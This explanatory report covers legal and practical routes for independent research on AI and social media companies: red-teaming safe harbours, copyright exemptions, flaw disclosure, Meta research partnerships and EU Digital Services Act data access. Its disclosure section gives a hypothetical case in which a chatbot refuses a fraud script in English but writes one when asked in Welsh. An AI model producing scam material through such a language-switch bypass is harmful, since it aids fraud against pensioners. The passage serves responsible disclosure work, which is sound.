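Under the legal promise, a company would treat the research as authorised, make no claim under the DMCA and waive any terms that forbade the test. In return, the researcher would have to report flaws promptly, keep the details private for an agreed period (usually 90 days), and avoid damaging systems or looking at other people's data. The company could not be the only judge of whether the researcher had acted in good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide that.

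The promise would not protect anyone from prosecution. In some countries it is a crime to generate certain images, even for a test. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to issue guidelines and, where appropriate, legal protection for this kind of research.

The technical promise is that the company won't penalise accounts for good-faith research, even when the findings could hurt its business. The paper offers two ways to carry this out:

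- Review in advance: a university or another trusted body, such as the US research resource NAIRR, decides who may run the tests. It gives those researchers access through its own account keys and is responsible for any misuse.
- Review afterwards: the company keeps control of access, but it answers applications within a set time, explains its decisions and hears appeals. It restores accounts that it suspended by mistake.

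Under advance review, the company no longer makes individual decisions, but it still has to agree on which institutions to trust. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the company could leave out its critics. They suggest that NAIRR help choose the institutions.

The paper also compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Only Google and Inflection gave users any explanation of how they enforced their rules. The team found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Most existing safe harbours covered only conventional security, so they could protect a researcher who found a way into other people's accounts but not one who got a chatbot to produce hate speech.

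After reading a draft of the paper, OpenAI changed its terms to extend its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the exact limits remained unclear. In a blog post published with the paper, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues named Cohere as the other exception. Cohere allowed adversarial attacks on its service if researchers disclosed flaws responsibly, but did not explicitly promise not to sue.

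Hundreds of people signed an open letter supporting the proposal. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, who had helped write the proposal, then took it to policymakers. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), they pointed out that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but had not done the same for AI safety research. In February 2025, Stanford HAI urged policymakers to make a safe harbour a top priority.

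### Would criminals claim protection too?

A developer may worry that a fraudster caught collecting scam scripts will claim to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what the person did. The fraudster would have to show a court that they had followed the rules, including reporting the flaw to the company. Someone who had used the scripts on victims could not show this. The argument comes from an earlier proposal for social media research, and it is convincing for lawsuits.

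The case for protecting researchers from account suspension is weaker, because a company that sees a stream of dangerous prompts has to decide quickly whether to act, and a criminal may need only a few more days of access. Longpre and colleagues accept that telling researchers from criminals is the hard part of promising not to suspend researchers' accounts, and that some exemptions may need approval in advance. They also argue that the present rules discourage honest researchers from studying flaws that criminals exploit anyway.

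The risk from a mistake has grown since 2024. In September 2026 OpenAI rated its forthcoming GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, and Google limited Gemini Cyber to vetted defenders, according to the security newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). Advance approval seems better for models this capable at hacking. An appeals process is probably enough for tests of biased or abusive answers, where a few more days of access would do little harm.

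### The copyright exemption

Researchers have also tried to get the law changed. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can make temporary exemptions to section 1201 on the advice of the US Copyright Office. Security researchers had already won an exemption, and a petition in 2023 asked for another to let researchers investigate bias in generative AI.

Kevin Klyman and Shayne Longpre argued for the exemption at a meeting with the Copyright Office in August 2024, alongside the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for security research. Both groups wanted it to cover all good-faith research into whether AI is trustworthy, not only research on security or safety, according to the Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024).

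The Office denied the request that October, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Office, concluded that the problems researchers described "arise from third-party control of online platforms" and not from section 1201. For example, an exemption from copyright law would not require OpenAI to reopen a researcher's account after closing it.

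Another federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), had supported an exemption modelled on the one for security research. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that Suzy Wilson, the Copyright Office's general counsel, said the NTIA treated the matter more as a policy question, while her own office considered what section 1201 empowered it to do.

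When it refused, the Copyright Office also said that several common methods of AI research do not violate section 1201. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy treats this as a gain for researchers in *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. People who break encryption or digital copy protection for AI research unrelated to security probably still face a risk under section 1201. The decision did not affect the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

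Petitions for the next round were due by 24 August 2026. Supporters have asked to renew the existing exemption for security research, among others, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions*. The Office intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which it will examine afresh. It has sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes, but its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* does not make clear whether AI research is among them. Supporters must send their evidence by 7 December 2026 and opponents by 22 February 2027. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

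### Reporting a flaw

A researcher who finds a flaw also needs someone to report it to. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes three changes, mostly borrowed from software security. Researchers would describe flaws in a standard report. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and protect the people who report them. A shared coordination centre would pass each report to everyone affected by the flaw, since a flaw in one company's model often appears in others.

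Suppose a doctoral student finds that a chatbot refuses to write a phone script for tricking pensioners out of their bank details when asked in English, but writes one when asked in Welsh. The student makes the request in Welsh 20 times and gets a usable script 14 times. That proves the flaw exists, but the true success rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. Another 180 attempts would give a much better estimate, but they would also make the account look like a fraudster's.

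Security rules can conflict with scientific practice. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic asks researchers to do only what is "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists, CyberScoop reported in January 2026. A student who follows that rule may not have enough data for a paper. Developers could solve this by approving a larger sample in advance under a broader disclosure programme.

Next, the student tries the same request on a rival's chatbot and finds it works there too. The standard report would give the exact version of each model, the date, the prompts, the success rate and the people who might be harmed. If there were a coordination centre, the student could send it one report instead of having to find the right contact at both companies.

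The first company accepts the report and asks for 90 days. The second replies that its security programme does not cover jailbreaks. Such exclusions are common, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, by Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave. Barton-Cooper, who has been through the process himself, describes inconsistent reporting channels and confidentiality agreements that keep flaws from the public. Both writers also suspect that companies play down the severity of what outsiders report. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release, and he and Barton-Cooper say that even established organisations have these problems.

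On day 45 the first company says it has fixed the flaw. The student repeats the test, and only one attempt in 20 succeeds. If the company's automatic filters had closed the student's account in the meantime, nobody outside the company could have confirmed the fix.

The second company has done nothing by day 90. The student publishes the success rates and explains that the weakness involves Welsh, but leaves out the exact prompts because they still work on the second chatbot. This warns the public and puts pressure on the company without giving criminals prompts that work. A determined reader could still work them out, so the student might wait longer to publish a flaw involving something more dangerous, such as biological weapons.

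Researchers may also have to negotiate the publication date. In its policy, Anthropic supports their right to publish but tells them not to disclose a vulnerability without notice from the company. It says it is asking only to coordinate the timing. Waiting is reasonable while a repair is in progress, but the student would need a final deadline so the wait isn't indefinite.

### HackerOne's standard promise

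In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) launched a safe harbour for AI research. Customers that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and not to take legal action over it. They also waive some restrictive terms of service and support the researcher if someone else sues over authorised work.

The promise covers attempts to get round a model's safeguards, which many security programmes exclude. According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a company should not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, and cannot withdraw protection afterwards. This meets the central legal demand of the 2024 proposal. The announcement contains no separate promise about account bans, although waiving the terms of service would remove the usual reason for a ban.

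A researcher may lose the safe harbour's protection by causing unnecessary damage, withholding findings until the company pays, or copying a model to build a competing product. Under HackerOne's standard wording, the protection applies only to the adopter's own systems, so a team testing a hospital's chatbot might need permission from both the hospital and the developer of the underlying model. Adopting the safe harbour also doesn't change which products a company has opened to testing, so a developer could adopt it and still leave out its main chatbot.

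HackerOne did not name any adopters in its announcement. It listed Anthropic, General Motors and Goldman Sachs among its customers, but customers have to opt in to the AI safe harbour. The older safe harbour, for conventional security research, is on by default for new programmes. Adopters display a badge on their HackerOne pages, so researchers can check before starting. HackerOne sells the programmes that the AI safe harbour covers, so it has a commercial interest in making the safe harbour standard.

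### Company access programmes

CyberScoop observed that frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control of outside research. In January 2026 OpenAI was running a network of outside testers selected through applications. OpenAI commissioned the work and chose the tester for each job. Some members worked as little as five to ten hours a year, which gives a professor little opportunity to pursue an independent question.

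Researchers could apply separately to another OpenAI programme for work on subjects such as safety and misuse, where they are more likely to bring their own questions. Free credits from a developer reduce the cost of a study but don't determine which tests are allowed. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that developers claimed to support outside research but didn't clearly state when red teaming would break their usage rules. A researcher with free credits should therefore get written permission for any prompts those rules forbid.

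Getting accepted can be difficult too. Many programmes did not notify rejected applicants, and researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI improved their chances. This favours people at well-connected universities.

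## Research partnerships with the company: lessons from social media data

A researcher with a paid account can question a chatbot but can't learn how the product affects the millions of people who use it. That evidence is in the company's records of what its users saw, typed and did. Social media researchers faced this problem years before AI researchers did. Their two large partnerships with Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) left an unusually full record of what happens when a company agrees to academics' requests for such data.

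### Social Science One

In spring 2018 Facebook was in trouble over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data from an academic. Within days, Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford were planning a partnership with the company, which became Social Science One. King and Persily (2019) write in *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships* that companies won't give complete access to a researcher who is free to publish without approval, so consultants get it and outside academics don't. Their solution was to split the access and the freedom to publish between different groups.

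The first group was a commission of senior academics. Its core members signed confidentiality agreements, could ask Facebook about any relevant data or policy, and gave up the right to publish research based on what they learned. They worked out which questions the data could answer and then announced an open competition. Researchers applied through their universities, and peer reviewers and ethics specialists assessed the proposals. The commission made the final choice, because only its members knew which topics would involve a lawsuit or a trade secret. The winners formed the second group, which received data and could publish without Facebook's consent.

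Eight charitable foundations with different politics pooled the money, and the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), an American non-profit, handled the grants. If Facebook broke the agreement, the commission had a duty to say so publicly.

Facebook kept the power to choose the general topic and, jointly with the foundations, the co-chairs. It could also intervene if a project put users' privacy, a court case or its "competitive standing", a broad category, at risk. It defined the topic so that the research was "entirely prospective", covering future elections, although much of the public anger was about the 2016 election.

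King and Persily reply that no company would join without such rights, and that charities and governments also restrict the topics they fund. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a researcher turned down by one foundation can apply to another, but nobody else had Facebook's data.

### Late data, then wrong data

SSRC's call for proposals, *Social Media and Democracy Research Grants* (2018), went out on 11 July 2018. Reviewers picked the first grantees without Facebook's input, as Social Science Space's *SSRC, Social Science One Name Social Media Research Grantees* (2019) reported the following May. By late August 2019, the 83 funded scholars had received only part of the data they expected, and SSRC said some could not complete their research.

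The foundations gave Facebook until 30 September to deliver the rest of the data. The SSRC stopped reviewing new proposals but promised to pay current researchers their full grants whether or not the data arrived (Nelson, 2019, *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson*). The foundations then decided not to extend their support beyond the end of the year. One of them, the Hewlett Foundation, blamed "technical and legal complexities". Facebook and Social Science One said they would continue without them.

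In December 2019 Social Science One's co-chairs and their European advisers used the only sanction the agreement gave them, which was to embarrass the company publicly. Their *Public Statement* called the situation "untenable" and cited "eternal delays and barriers from both within and beyond the company". Researchers waited almost two years for the data, according to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025).

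Privacy was one reason for the delay. The main dataset counted how often Facebook users had viewed, clicked and shared web links. Before releasing it, Facebook added random noise to the counts, a technique called differential privacy, so that nobody could use the totals to work out what one person had done. If the noise typically moves a count up or down by 2,000, it hardly affects the figure for a link with a million views but makes the figure for a link with 300 views useless on its own.

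Noise also weakens the patterns that researchers look for. In a simple regression, random error in the explanatory variable shrinks the estimated effect to V/(V+N) of its true size, where V is the variance of the true values and N is the variance of the noise. If the two are equal, the researcher finds only half the real effect. Researchers who know how much noise the company added can correct for this, but the corrected estimate is less precise.

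Undisclosed errors are much harder to correct. When it emerged in 2021 that Facebook's data had left out nearly half of the users, researchers had already produced several papers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that Facebook did this on purpose, but they object that outsiders had nothing to check the data against. They add that Facebook cited privacy when it restricted academics' data but gave private companies less restricted data for free.

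Levi and Rajala (2020), in *Alternatives to Social Science One*, thought it was reasonable to put a third party between the company and researchers for highly sensitive data about individuals, but perhaps not for every kind of data. Given the delays, a team that needs only non-sensitive aggregate data should probably look for a simpler arrangement.

### The 2020 election study

For the 2020 US election, Meta tried having its own researchers work alongside academics. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, describes who did what.

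Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University, who already chaired Social Science One committees, led the outside team and chose 15 more researchers. Meta could not veto their choices, though all the original members had previously been involved with Social Science One. Meta paid for recruitment, surveys and participants' fees. The academics took no money from the company for themselves or for student assistants.

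Meta's staff wrote the code that turned raw records into tables, and ran most of the first analyses. The academics reviewed the code, watched results appear on shared screens and, where they could, repeated the analyses on a secure Meta system that held data without names. The team registered its hypotheses and methods on 23 September 2020, before the main experiments began, but made the plans public only later. If the two sides disagreed about a paper, named academics had the final say.

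Meta's veto came early. It reviewed each plan for legal, privacy and practical problems before anyone analysed data, so it could stop a study at that stage. Once there were results, it could request changes only to protect confidential or personal information. (AI developers often ask for a similar review when outsiders test unreleased models.)

Confidentiality covered Meta's business information as well as users' private information. Meta considered the number of minutes people spent on its apps sensitive, so the advertising paper could report use only relative to the sample's average. Readers can tell that one person used Facebook twice as much as another, but not how many hours a day either spent on it.

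The team also found that a processing error had attached the wrong advertising data to Instagram users. By then the project had cut the links between the research data and people's accounts to protect their privacy, so it could recover correct data for only 13% of the Instagram participants. The error did not affect the paper's experimental results, but it prevented most of the planned description of what Instagram users had seen.

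### The chronological feed

Facebook's algorithm normally decides which posts appear at the top of a user's feed. In one of the experiments, Andrew Guess and colleagues showed some users the newest posts first instead, to find out whether the algorithm was making people more politically extreme.

The participants were American adults who had accepted an invitation at the top of their Facebook or Instagram feed. They were randomly assigned to keep the algorithmic feed or get a chronological one, and the experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. In a companion experiment on Facebook, only 1.3% of those who saw the invitation agreed to take part, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023).

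People given the chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. But the researchers found no significant change in polarisation, knowledge of the election or turnout.

The researchers cautioned that three months may be too short to change political attitudes, and that people with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose own feeds the algorithm had arranged. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to being a non-smoker in an office full of smokers. They also argue that harms which build up over years may not reverse in a few weeks. The experiment is therefore good evidence that switching off the algorithm for three months does little to change a user's politics, but it doesn't show what politics would be like if the algorithm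 had never existed.

### "Independence by permission"

The project had an official observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, whom Meta did not employ. He attended more than 500 hours of meetings and conducted 41 interviews with Meta's researchers and members of the outside team. He also talked to research funders and other academics. In *Science* in 2023, he called the research rigorous and trustworthy but argued that the project should not be a model for others, because the academics had "independence by permission". He explained his reasons to Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

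The academics who worked with Meta could switch off existing features, but Meta did not let them design new ones, such as a feed meant to reduce polarisation. They also never had the raw data on their own computers.

The academics also didn't always know what to ask for. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything more. One team asked for data on who followed whom and was refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that network data would have been possible, since another team in the project was using a different kind. Wagner could not tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding.

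Meta also influenced the order of publication. Its staff recommended starting with the experiments, which they privately expected to show the smallest effects. Those papers came out first, and many headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for America's divisions. Wagner points out that experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in a leading journal, so the advice may have been sincere. A study of the whole flow of political information on Facebook would have taken longer, and its lead author was an assistant professor who needed the paper for tenure.

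The academics had full control over the text of their papers but not over what the public heard about them. Meta's publicity department wanted to release a statement by Nick Clegg, then the company's head of global affairs, before the papers appeared. Stroud and Tucker objected, and Meta delayed it. The statement it eventually released presented the four papers as part of a growing body of research that found little evidence against Meta's platforms. *Science* and Wagner both disagreed with that reading.

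### An algorithm that changed during the experiment

A year later, in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) raised a more serious objection. They pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the news feed around the election, some of them to hold back false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had therefore compared the chronological feed with a different algorithm from the one people used in ordinary times, and their paper did not report the changes.

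Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower with the algorithm than with the chronological feed. Bagchi and colleagues used link data from Social Science One and found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views on Facebook dropped by about 24% between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021. That period includes 51 of the 91 days of Guess and colleagues' experiment.

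A rough calculation indicates how much this matters. If the chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content is set at 100, the algorithm's is about 59. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop on those 51 days, the algorithm's share would have been about 68 without those changes. That is still lower than the chronological feed's share, but by 32% instead of 41%. Bagchi and colleagues warn that the two studies define "untrustworthy" differently and that a surge of election rumours may have inflated their estimate.

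Guess and colleagues had already acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. *Science* editor Holden Thorp decided that the paper did not need a correction but published an editorial to alert readers, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Meta said it had been open with the researchers about its actions at the time, but the paper did not tell readers about them.

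The academics had registered their plans in advance, but Meta didn't have to register changes to its product. Bagchi and colleagues note that a company that knows it is being studied could therefore improve its algorithm while the study runs. They don't accuse Meta of doing so, and an election gave it reason enough to act against false rumours.

The argument continued in 2025, when two of the project's academics, González-Bailón and Lazer, published *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*. They rejected a charge that such research had let industry control how variables were coded. *Reply to González-Bailón et al* answered that findings are hard to replicate when they rest on a platform's own classifiers, the software that sorts users and posts into categories. Both sides have a point, because the academics had final say over the analysis, but Meta's software had estimated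 which users were liberal and which conservative.

A weaker complaint concerns the part of the project where people left Facebook, in which votes for Trump fell by 2.6%. This result was significant by the usual standard (p = 0.015), but not after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they were testing (q = 0.076). Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that Meta had used looser standards in its own papers on the benefits of its products. But researchers who test 20 outcomes at the usual 5% level should expect about one false positive, so the adjustment was good practice, and the criticism applies better to Meta's earlier papers.

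Some researchers have since worked without the company's involvement. During the 2024 presidential campaign, an American team used a browser extension to change how much hostile political content 1,256 volunteers saw on X over ten days. Polarisation rose when volunteers saw more of it and fell when they saw less, Science Media Centre España reports. This doesn't refute the Meta experiment, which changed the order of the whole feed on different platforms. Gauthier and Hodler (2026) used a setting that let X users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. Neither team needed a company's engineers to change the feed, but X could block both methods by redesigning its site.

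### Teenagers' data without the content

Meta has also been working with the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes transparent research, on the well-being of teenagers. Four selected laboratories receive data about teenage users, but they may not ask which posts those teenagers saw, liked or shared, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues. Meta's own researchers had looked at this and found that content related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. An academic who knows only how long each teenager spent online could correctly report a small average effect and miss the group at risk.

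The project uses registered reports, in which a journal reviews the study plan and promises to publish whatever the result. This prevents anyone from suppressing a finding after the plan is accepted. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that a company could still look through its data first and offer academics only the questions with favorable answers, though they don't show that Meta did this.

### OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab

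In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies on whether people become emotionally attached to ChatGPT, one using OpenAI's records and the other a randomised trial.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated tools to search more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for emotional cues and surveyed more than 4,000 users. They found that a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of these cues.

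*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial in which researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three versions of the chatbot with three kinds of task, and measured four outcomes, including problematic use. Phang and colleagues report that talking to ChatGPT by voice had mixed effects, which depended on people's initial emotional state and their total use.

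Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the researchers could compare kinds of use but couldn't tell whether people would have been better off without a chatbot. They set a minimum time but did not assign people to light or heavy use. So if heavy users felt worse at the end, the chatbot may have harmed them, or unhappy people may have turned to it more.

The trial was also small for this purpose. Each of the nine groups had about 109 people. A difference between two groups that size must be at least 0.38 standard deviations (a measure of how much people vary) for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Comparing the three versions of the chatbot, with about 327 people each, lowers that minimum to 0.22. In the 2020 election project, leaving Facebook for six weeks improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, an effect that took nearly 20,000 participants to detect.

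Rare problems are even harder to find in a trial. If ChatGPT seriously affects one user in 100, a trial of 981 people would include about ten such users, while OpenAI's records would include nearly all of them. This makes the platform analysis the more valuable half of the project, but outsiders can't repeat it. The MIT researchers could study the messages of people who had joined their trial, but the 3 million conversations belonged to OpenAI's customers and stayed under the company's control. An independent team therefore can't check how well the automated tools labelled those conversations or whether a different selection would have given a different picture.

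### What to put in the contract

A university negotiating a partnership with an AI developer can ask for terms that would have prevented, or at least exposed, most of these failures.

| What went wrong | Term to seek |
|---|---|
| Facebook had delivered only part of its data a year after the call for proposals | A list of every data field with a delivery date, and funding that continues if the company is late |
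| Nearly half of the users were missing from the data | A right for an independent statistician to compare the data with a sample of the raw records, and a duty on the company to report errors |
| Meta made 63 changes to its feed around the election | A dated log of changes to the product, which the researchers may publish |
| Academics learned too late that network data was available | An inventory of relevant data and internal studies before they choose their questions |
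| The papers that Meta expected to show the smallest effects came out first | Academic control over the order of publication |
| Meta wanted to comment before the papers appeared | No company statement about the findings before publication |
| Meta withheld minutes of use as business information | A narrow definition of "confidential", and written reasons for each refusal that the researchers may print |
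| The project cut the links to users' accounts before it found an error | A third party that keeps the links securely until outsiders have checked the results |

The log of changes is especially important for AI because providers sometimes replace a model without notice. If that happened on day 10 of a 28-day trial, participants would spend most of the trial using a different chatbot from the one the researchers meant to test. The developer could keep one version running unchanged for a trial of a thousand people, but probably not for a study of its whole public service, because it has to be free to fix a dangerous fault. Researchers studying the whole service would have to rely on the log instead.

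Contracts should also cover what happens to the data after the study. The University of Michigan has archived data from the 2020 election study for other researchers, according to ICPSR's *Data from U.S. 2020 Presidential Election Facebook and Instagram Study Now Available* (2023). The American National Election Studies (ANES), a separate survey, holds its Facebook data only with Meta's permission. ANES (2023) warns that the data may have to be removed when Meta's agreement with Stanford expires, by January 2031 at the latest. If the data were removed, nobody could recheck a paper that relied on them.

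A single professor has little power to insist on any of this, since the developer can find a less demanding partner. Social Science One negotiated one data agreement for all its researchers, and a group of universities could negotiate a set of minimum terms in the same way. The universities still couldn't force an unwilling company to take part, which is one reason the EU has since given researchers a legal right to some platform data.

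Researchers can more easily hold out for good terms, or leave, when their funding doesn't come from the company. The SSRC's promise to pay grants in full meant that researchers could give up on Facebook's data without losing their funding. A team whose salaries come from the developer would find it much harder to leave.

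## Requesting data by legal right under the EU Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, obliges the largest services to share data with researchers whom the companies did not choose. This gives researchers who study those services an alternative to negotiating with a company. A university that holds out for better terms in a negotiation may end up with no data.

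The duty applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, once the European Commission has designated them. A company that breaks the Act can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

The research must concern what the Act calls systemic risks. These include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being. Researchers may also study whether a company's measures against these risks work. Someone who only wants a large dataset to test a new statistical method doesn't qualify.

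### Public and non-public data

Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on a service, such as public posts, while Article 40(4) covers data that only the company holds, such as records of which posts each user saw. The comparison below draws on the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), a guide from the Commission's research service.

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
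|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | Researchers at universities, non-profits and similar bodies | Researchers affiliated with a research organisation |
| Where to apply | The company | A national regulator |
| Conditions | Independence from commercial interests, disclosed funding, data security, and no more data than the study needs | The same, plus a promise to publish the results free of charge |
| Who decides | The company, under the Commission's supervision | The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base |

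Public data should be quicker to get, because companies must provide it without undue delay, and in real time if that is technically possible. But the company judges the application. A researcher who thinks a refusal was wrong can tell a regulator or the Commission, which won't rule on the individual case but may act if it suspects a wider pattern.

Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, oversees most of the large platforms because their European headquarters are in Ireland. It can't request public data on a researcher's behalf. According to the regulator's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, researchers must check whether public data would meet their needs before they apply for non-public data.

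### From application to publication

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050*, usually called the delegated act, sets out the procedure for requesting non-public data. It took effect on 29 October 2025.

Researchers first decide what data to request. Each company must publish a catalogue of its data, but researchers may also request data that isn't listed. The delegated act's examples of data include what individual users saw and clicked, who is connected to whom, how advertisers targeted people, and the results of tests on new features. A catalogue could have helped the academics in Meta's 2020 election study, who learned too late that network data was available. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a set of notes on a keynote by Katrin Weller of the German social science institute GESIS, describes the catalogues so far as "underdeveloped and highly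 superficial".

The team then applies through an online portal. Each member has to prove affiliation with a research organisation, declare independence from commercial interests relevant to the project, and promise to publish the results free of charge. The team also lists the project's funders, explains why it needs the data, and describes how it will keep the data safe. A study of several platforms requires a separate application for each.

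Researchers can apply to the regulator in their own country or in the company's. The regulator in the company's country makes the decision either way. If researchers apply in their own country, the regulator there sends it an initial assessment. The deciding regulator has 80 working days (about four months), but can take longer if it explains why. It may also consult experts, who must have no ties to the researchers or the company.

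If the regulator approves the application, the applicants become "vetted researchers" for that project. The regulator then sends the company a "reasoned request", which states when access must start and end, and on what terms. For example, the company might transfer the data to the university or let the researchers analyse it on a secure system. The company can suggest terms, but the regulator sets them and publishes a summary of the request.

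The company can ask for changes to a data request only if it doesn't have the data or if sharing it would create a significant vulnerability, such as a security hole or the exposure of trade secrets. Commercial considerations can justify stricter safeguards but don't automatically justify a refusal. This gives researchers more protection than Social Science One did, where Facebook could intervene on commercial grounds.

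If the regulator rejects the changes, the company has five working days to ask for mediation. The regulator may decline. If it agrees, the two sides have 20 working days to appoint a mediator and begin, then up to 40 working days for talks, which the company pays for. If the talks fail, the regulator's decision stands. The initial assessment and mediation could therefore take 145 working days, or nearly seven months, not counting the time the regulator takes to consider the proposed changes.

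The company can also go to court at any stage of mediation. In Ireland, a company that believes a researcher is not entitled to any data may need to appeal as soon as it receives the reasoned request, according to the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*.

Once access begins, the company must supply the documentation needed to understand the data, including codebooks and changelogs. It can't restrict the use of standard analytical tools unless the regulator's terms allow it. But the delegated act doesn't provide for an independent check of the data against the company's raw records, so a dataset could still leave out half the users, as one from Facebook once did.

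When the researchers publish, the delegated act gives the company no general right to review their manuscript, though the terms of access may include a confidentiality agreement. Peer review is a harder problem because the researchers may not be allowed to show sensitive data to a journal's reviewers, who would then have to judge the paper without it.

### A rejected application

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi describe one of the first applications for non-public data. Their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams had spread political content on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election. Two members of the team had already taken part in a pilot project on Article 40.

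They applied through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator refused the application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of the seven conditions.

The first failure was in proving that the applicants were researchers. All three worked full time at universities, but their documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator. They had also assumed that Dutch administrative law would apply, but the Dutch regulator only gave a non-binding opinion, and Irish law governed the decision. Applicants should prepare their documents for the regulator that will decide, even if they file in their own country.

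The regulator also found that the applicants hadn't said enough about their independence from commercial interests, which doesn't mean that it found a conflict of interest. A university post is clearly not sufficient proof of independence on its own. The delegated act suggests a declaration as one way to prove it, but Goanta and Iamnitchi don't report what would have been enough. A cautious applicant could list each team member's grants, consultancies, shares and recent employers, and explain why none of these gives the member a stake in the result.

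Data security was another weakness. The team had used the same kind of security plan that had won it research grants. Weller's list of what applicants now need, reported by Bruns, includes a data management plan, an assessment of privacy risks and compliance with international information security standards. A professor can't guarantee all this alone. Goanta and Iamnitchi advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start. If two universities take part, they also have to agree who is liable for a leak.

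The team hadn't sufficiently justified the data or the time period it requested. It had asked for public posts that TikTok's research tool failed to deliver, and for non-public material such as reported content and internal moderation guidelines. Under the delegated act, applicants must show that each request is necessary and explain why no other available source will do. For example, a team might ask only for political live streams from the eight weeks before an election, explain why it chose eight weeks, and attach evidence that the public tool misses some of those streams.

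Finally, the team hadn't explained clearly enough what it would publish and how it would protect people's data. Even a table of totals can identify someone if, say, a small town has only one political influencer. Applicants could deal with this by promising not to publish figures for groups below a certain size.

Goanta and Iamnitchi concluded that they had treated a legal procedure too much like a grant application. They also regretted applying so early, because weak applications waste the time of regulators with limited staff. But the earliest applicants had little official guidance. MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) reported that the Irish regulator published its guidance on 20 February, the day after the refusal.

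Most of these failures look fixable, and strict checks are reasonable when the data could reveal people's political views or private habits. But the procedure favours universities with large legal departments, which may not employ the researchers with the best questions.

### The first year of requests

The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026. That is fewer than two a week across the EU since the portal opened. Most asked for data from social media platforms, and their subjects included illegal content, advertising and AI features. No researcher had yet obtained access, a Commission official said in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026), but the official added that the process was improving after a difficult start.

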